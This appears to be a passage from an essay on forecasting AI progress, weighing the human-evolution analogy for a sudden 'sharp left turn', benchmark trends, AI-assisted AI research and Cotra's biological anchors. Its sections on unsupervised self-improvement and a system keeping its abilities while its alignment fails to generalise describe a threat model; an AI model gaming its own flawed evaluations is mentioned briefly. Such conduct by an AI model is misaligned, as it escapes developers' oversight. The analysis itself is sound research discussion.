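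Pope illustrates the general point with an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode. Engineers at another company worry that their own cars might do the same, until they discover that EVO-Inc is run by "insane space clowns" who used armed landmines as hubcaps. The engineers can stop worrying about EVO-Inc, because they don't use landmines. Their cars could still catch fire through a faulty fuel tank, but they would learn nothing about preventing that from EVO-Inc's crashes. If they tried to apply lessons from those crashes, they might add armour between the driver and the wheels and leave the fuel tank as it was.

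Pope uses the example to argue that two similar outcomes are evidence about each other only when they have similar causes. This is close to Bartha's requirement that an analogy have no critical difference between source and target. Pope concludes that once we know what caused the human jump, and that AI development lacks this cause, forecasts of AI progress should not use the jump, even as an illustration.

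### Whether one explanation is enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks Pope dismisses too much. He argues that two cases can differ in their details and still share some broader cause. For example, if a carmaker that fitted its cars with landmines had come to dominate the market, that would be alarming evidence about whether companies notice obvious dangers. Mowshowitz also argues that if humans had progressed slowly and steadily for millions of years, people would find this reassuring about AI, so the sudden progress that actually happened should make them somewhat more worried.

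Pope replied that the example excludes shared causes by design, and that slow, steady human progress would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning systems improve. He put the disagreement in terms of probability. Suppose that there may be general features of learning systems that cause jumps in evolution and AI alike. Let a be the probability someone gives to this beforehand, and q the probability that humans would have jumped without any such features. If the jump was certain to happen with them, then after learning about it the probability should be

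a / (a + (1 − a)q).

Someone who starts at 20% should move to 83% if q is 5%, because the jump would otherwise be very surprising. If q is 50%, the probability rises only to 33%. If q is 100%, which is roughly Pope's view, it stays at 20%.

The value of q depends on how well anyone understands the human transition. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals had many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do so. If passing on learning was so valuable and monkeys already had these neurons, it is strange that they went so long without benefiting from it.

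A reader defended Pope by saying that these channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver inherits the dam, but there is little sign that beavers improve dam-building from one generation to the next. On this view, Pope was wrong to say that everything animals learned was lost, but animals mostly lacked a way to keep improving on what earlier generations had learned.

This repair saves much of Pope's explanation, but it doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate improvements. Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search, in which ideas and practices spread between brains. An idea can spread through a population if each person who holds it passes it to more than one new person on average; otherwise it tends to disappear. A small change could have moved human culture past this threshold. Fire, language and trade may also have mattered, and Kulveit thinks the evidence is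 too poor to separate their effects.

It is hard to tell what caused the human jump, partly because genes have kept changing in response to culture. Human children learn from others much more readily than young chimpanzees do, but this doesn't show that the ability caused the jump. It may partly be a result of complex culture, since selection has continued for perhaps ten thousand generations after that culture began. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't show that a store of unused harmlessness in their ancestors caused dogs to evolve.

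Pope's rule about causes is correct, but he is too confident that he knows the cause. Someone as unsure as Kulveit should choose a value of q between the extremes. The human case is then still some evidence that learning systems can jump in capability, but much weaker evidence than Yudkowsky and Soares take it to be.

Kulveit also disputes the claim that AI has no blocked channel, because a language model loses what it learns in one conversation before the next begins. But developers can train later models on some conversations, and agents can save notes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, which let them build on one another's discoveries. If developers found a reliable way to make what a model learns in use last, progress might speed up for a reason similar to the one Pope gives for humans. The gain would probably be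 smaller, because training has already given the models most of what people have written down.

### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes is worried about a different gap. He pointed out in 2023 that language models couldn't yet learn autonomously, unlike humans and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Humanity as a whole worked out mathematics and physics without a teacher, by trying ideas, keeping those that worked and building on them. An AI that could do the same at a computer's speed might improve rapidly even if ordinary pretraining never produces a jump.

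Pope replied that autonomous learning requires a system to judge its own work better than it can produce it. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and correctly identifies the five good ones. Training on those five improves the model, and the process can repeat. In chess this can continue for a long time, because the rules determine the result of every game. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify each proof. But nobody has a quick and reliable test of which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. After a few rounds of training on such problems, a model may only be learning to produce work that scores well on its own flawed evaluations.

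This makes a jump across every field at once less likely and jumps in fields with reliable checks more likely, which fits the success of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. AI could therefore be far ahead of people in some subjects while still needing their judgement in others.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the case for a sharp left turn with the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Developers who check a system at every stage can correct it as it learns. A system that learns by itself for a long time is more like humanity in his story about "Ev", a designer who goes away for 100,000 years. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, although he suggests some approaches that might work.

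Pope is more optimistic. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, a developer who changes a model's architecture may have to adjust the settings for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the technique should still work. His examples are good evidence about advances that people design and test one at a time, but they don't cover the case that concerns Byrnes, in which the system keeps learning while nobody checks it.

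### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Benchmarks now provide a direct record of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 analysis of the same trend gives 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the latest models are close to the trend.

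Progress looks very different on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. Humans can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. It reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), less than six months after releasing the test.

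The two records are compatible, because a modest improvement in each step of a task can look like a new ability when the test counts only finished tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, so it completes the task with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90%, the completion rate rises from 1% to 12%. At 98%, it is 67%.

Averaging then hides the jumps. If an index averages 50 tests and a different test goes from 0% to 100% each month, the index rises by two points a month for more than four years, even though each skill appears suddenly. The commenter made the same argument in reply to Ngo about culture, where abrupt changes in separate skills can add up to steady growth.

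Neither calculation proves what caused the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Developers may have worked on similar tasks once they knew about the test. The software around a model also makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. An apparent jump between two models could therefore come partly from better software.

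These results support one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that a system's abilities may be hard to predict from its predecessors. A developer who looked only at scores from March would have badly underestimated the models of September. But Yudkowsky's argument is about a change that makes a system capable in many fields at once, and such a jump should appear in a broad index. So far the index has shown one acceleration, to a little under twice the earlier rate, far less than the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimates for culture.

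The index is also limited as evidence because its scale is constructed, so a 15-point difference may matter more in practice at one level than at another. Yudkowsky's theory allows a smooth trend before a threshold, and Soares wrote in 2022 that good answers to moral questions from models that hadn't yet taken the turn wouldn't reassure him. The steady trend is therefore only modest evidence against them. The stronger evidence for Christiano is that AI systems are already useful for difficult work while still falling short of people in other ways, since no animal is in a similar position between chimpanzees and humans.

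### Whether AI research is the counterpart of culture

Pope himself thinks that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz considers both close counterparts of culture. AI systems may work out how to train other AI systems, much as people worked out how to teach other people.

The second cause is the closer match, as Pope also thinks. A model that gathers results from biology experiments and trains its successor on them is passing on knowledge, much as a teacher or a book does. But AI research can also change the learner itself, for example by finding a better training method. While culture transformed human life, the brain's structure changed very little, and nobody could deliberately improve it. The human case is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a process could go, which might be faster or slower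 than that case suggests.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months may still have little effect on the speed of research. Suppose that these percentages measured time, that Claude finished its share instantly, and that people took as long as before over the rest. Research would then be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The formula is the same as the one for copying skills. A share that grows steadily has little effect for a long time and a very large one near the end, because the work that still needs people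 limits the overall speed.

Faster research also has to lead to better AI, which then has to speed up research again. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total gain never exceeds twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...). If each leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself until it runs short of something, such as computing power or experiments. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) conclude that AI's feedback into its own development is not yet self-sustaining.

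A threshold like the one Kulveit suggests for culture may also exist in AI research, and AI may be approaching it. The evidence for this comes from measurements of AI research. The chimpanzee comparison adds only a precedent for a process that changes speed when its results begin to build on themselves. Unlike our ancestors, who had no way of knowing they were near such a threshold, AI companies can measure how much of their research still depends on people, how much faster it goes with AI, and how large an improvement each gain in speed produces.

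## Forecasting human-level AI from the computation evolution used

Some forecasters predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation evolution used to produce a human mind, then asking when developers will be able to afford that much. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which she expects to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

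As Epoch AI explains, Cotra treats the brain as a "proof of concept". Some amount of computation "trained" it, so a similar amount might train an AI. But it isn't obvious what to count as the brain's training, so Cotra tried six answers, which she called biological anchors. They range in size from one person's upbringing to all of animal evolution.

### The two anchors

Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The evolution anchor is the number of operations that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved.

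Nearly all animals have neurons, so neurons probably appeared when animals split from other complex life, around 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses nematodes, a group of small worms, to represent it. She assumes that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10,000 operations a second. This gives

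10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second = 10²⁵ operations a second,

10²⁵ operations a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs between infancy and its most productive age, which Cotra puts at about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

The anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude because they map evolution to training differently. The evolution anchor assumes that training has to repeat the whole search that produced the brain, and it includes the computation from every animal's life in that search. The lifetime anchor assumes that training is like an upbringing, as Byrnes and Pope think, and that engineers have already supplied whatever a baby inherits. If pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and an upbringing, as Amodei thinks, almost any figure from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is possible.

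| Factor | Cotra's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ seconds | Roughly a factor of two, from rounding |
| Animals alive at once | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ to 10²² for nematodes today |
| Operations a second in each | 10⁴ | A rough guess, based on a worm with about 7,500 connections between neurons |
| Operations a second in a human brain | 10¹⁵ | The brain's connections carry between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, and nobody knows how many operations each is worth |
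| Time to reach peak productivity | 10⁹ seconds | Less than a factor of two if 18 years is enough |

A different method gives a much larger estimate of evolution's computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons at any time, and raise this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second. Simulating all these neurons for a billion years of evolution would then take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, some 3,000 times Cotra's estimate. The most detailed neuron models would raise the total by up to seven orders of magnitude, while cruder models of whole groups of neurons would lower it by two or three.

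### How Cotra used them

Cotra expected developers to need more computation than the lifetime anchor suggested, so she moved the middle of the lifetime estimate up a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10²⁷ operations. AI models already needed far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Babies may also inherit expectations about faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. Finally, human technology tends to cost much more to manufacture than its natural counterparts.

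She thought engineers could improve on natural selection, but she kept the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹, partly because she might have left out some of evolution's computation, such as the work done by DNA in early animals with few neurons. She gave both estimates a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a probability of about 10% and the lifetime anchor about 5%. She was sceptical of the lifetime anchor because it implied that companies could probably have trained transformative AI already, or could do so for between $30 million and $1 billion. If so, she would have expected one of them to try. She gave about 65% to three anchors that start from the size of the human brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. She gave another 10% to the possibility that AI needs even more computation than evolution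 used.

The remaining 10% went to an anchor based on the genome. It assumes that developers need to train only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, even if the resulting model is as large as a brain. Cotra checked this against mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. On this assumption, training a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that could learn this way, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

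### Comparison with today's training runs

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the lifetime anchor and half of Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷. She thought that if the lifetime anchor was right, there was an even chance that 10²⁷ operations would be enough with 2020 methods. Developers now have better methods, but AI still hasn't raised world economic growth to anything like 30%. So the original lifetime anchor was too low, and the adjusted one looks doubtful. Training may still resemble an upbringing, because the brain may simply have a better learning algorithm, as Sutskever suspects.

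The same training run used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. If the computation in the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed to close the gap is

log(10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log g = log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log g.

If computation grows fivefold a year, the gap would close in about 20 years, in 2046. Better algorithms shorten the wait by reducing the computation needed for a given result. If they make each operation three times as useful every year, effective computation grows fifteenfold a year and the gap closes in about 12 years, around the end of 2037. Counting algorithmic gains from 2020 to 2025 would take off about two more years.

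Newer models may have used much more computation than the 2025 estimate, but this hardly affects the result, because a run a hundred times larger would still be 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor. The result depends more on whether growth can continue for so long. Part of that growth comes from rising spending, and if a training run cost $1 billion now and the cost tripled each year, it would exceed the world's annual output within 11 years. The 12-year calculation also needs almost six orders of magnitude of improvement in algorithms, while Cotra allowed for only about five on the evolution anchor.

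The capabilities of existing models are a more basic reason to doubt the evolution anchor. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nervous systems performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations every 50 seconds. If training were as inefficient as evolution, the largest run of 2025 should have produced something like the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably similar to tiny jellyfish. Cotra made the same argument about AlphaStar, which used less than a second's worth of evolution's computation.

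Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training data already contains some of what evolution and culture achieved. This advantage makes the comparison less direct, but developers can keep using that data and don't need to repeat the work.

### Whether evolution's costs apply to engineers

Much of what natural selection did had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a great deal of it shaped metabolism, which a machine that runs on electricity doesn't need, and contests between immune systems and parasites. Selection also often favoured less intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could instead reward intelligence directly and set tests that become harder in small steps.

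Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on food and space. Luck also had a large effect on which animals bred, and an engineer could measure ability more accurately.

It is very hard to say how much computation these improvements would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's figure by these amounts leaves 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ operations, and a modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁶ in about ten seconds. The estimate is too uncertain to use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

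The anchor could also be too low, because it includes only the computation in nervous systems. Animals evolved in the real world, but developers who wanted to evolve an AI would have to simulate an environment, which takes additional computation. An exact physical simulation would require far more computation than is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler environment designed to test reasoning would probably work better, which seems right given how much models have learned from text, mathematics and code.

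Yudkowsky rejects this whole method because engineers and evolution use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. He draws a comparison with power, since a human brain uses about 20 watts but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. The amount of computation required depends on what developers know, and they learn more every year. He therefore thought one could predict that estimates based on repeating evolution would be too high, even before anyone knew which better method would replace it.

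*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions about how developers will build AI that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. The high anchors can also support the more modest claim, made in Cold Takes, that developers will probably be able to afford even evolution-sized training runs this century if models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra estimated.

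Yudkowsky is right about the evolution anchor, since nobody has shown that training uses computation the way natural selection did. His electricity example is less convincing against forecasts based on computation in general, because models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation. Developers can measure this improvement directly, without relying on estimates about nematodes.

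### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 she moved her median estimate to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the report and found that Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually about tripled each year. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed, a gap that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

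Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could yet measure progress on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

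In a 2025 assessment, John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got an estimated date of 2030. Correcting a few growth rates changed the estimate a lot. We don't yet know whether the new estimate is right, and some of the figures behind it are projections of what companies will do rather than measurements.

The evolution anchor had little to do with the report's successes or its main mistake. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The dates would be almost the same if the forecast used only the size of the human brain and assumed that AI must learn tasks lasting hours or days. The deciding factor was how quickly developers improved their algorithms, which is not part of Cotra's calculation of 10⁴¹.

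### If blind evolution could do it

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any particular amount of computation. They argue that evolution shows that human-level AI is achievable. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft, and human brains likewise show that matter can be intelligent. If a process with no foresight could produce human brains, capable engineers should be able to produce something similar before long.

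Shulman and Bostrom point out that this last step needs a separate argument that engineers are good enough at finding designs to match what evolution achieved. Someone who is already very confident in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

The argument also assumes that intelligence was fairly easy for evolution to produce, and the fact that humans exist doesn't establish this. Whether intelligent life arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

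If our ancestors were extremely lucky, the evolution anchor isn't an upper limit on the computation needed to copy evolution's method. Suppose only one attempt in a million leads to intelligence. Developers would then have to repeat evolution about a million times on average, which would take 10⁴⁷ operations instead of 10⁴¹.

Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our existence in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Every observer who evolved finds that evolution produced intelligence, so this observation favours neither theory. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours theories on which there are more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers, so this assumption makes extreme luck very improbable. Some people find it suspicious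 that we could reach such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence.

### Evidence from octopuses and crows

Other intelligent animals provide better evidence because the selection effect doesn't guarantee that they exist. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can make tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

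Suppose that under one theory a second intelligent lineage evolves on 1% of the planets where a civilisation evolves, and under another it evolves on all of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding octopuses on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory against the first by 100. So evolving memory, learning and tool use from a very simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

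This evidence covers only the middle of the path to human intelligence. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems may have evolved only once, so their evolution could have been very unlikely. We also don't know whether evolution could build on a crow's kind of intelligence to reach ours, and we have no second example of human-level intelligence. But the first species to master technology may prevent others from doing so, and humans have driven many species to extinction, so the lack of a second example isn't strong evidence that this last step is difficult.

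The timing of evolution gives some further information. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets that complete all of them in time, the share that finish within the first fraction f of the period is about

fⁿ.

Earth may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion when humans appeared, so f is 0.8. If there were seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish this early, compared with only about 1% if there were 20. A theory that requires hundreds of lucky steps therefore fits our history badly, although a single step could still have been extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also use this model to argue that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

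This evidence moderately supports the idea that engineers can build human-level intelligence, especially if they can already build something that does the job of neurons. It doesn't indicate when they might succeed.

### From insect brains to human brains

Other forecasters compare AI models with animals by brain size. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons, a frog about 16 million, a pigeon 310 million and a dog 2.3 billion. Christiano has described roughly what each tenfold increase in computing power produced in nature, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and non-human primates to humans. If AI follows the same progression, developers could estimate what the next tenfold increase will bring.

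The African elephant is a hard case because it has about 250 billion neurons, almost three times as many as a person, yet humans are more intelligent. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement, so counting only neurons in the cortex would put humans back above elephants. But someone who chooses which neurons to count so that humans come out on top can't then use the ranking as evidence that size explains intelligence.

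AI models are also hard to rank against animals. Cotra's framework placed the models of 2020 somewhere between bees and mice in ability. GPT-3 could write a passable essay that year, but it couldn't find food or avoid predators as a mouse can.
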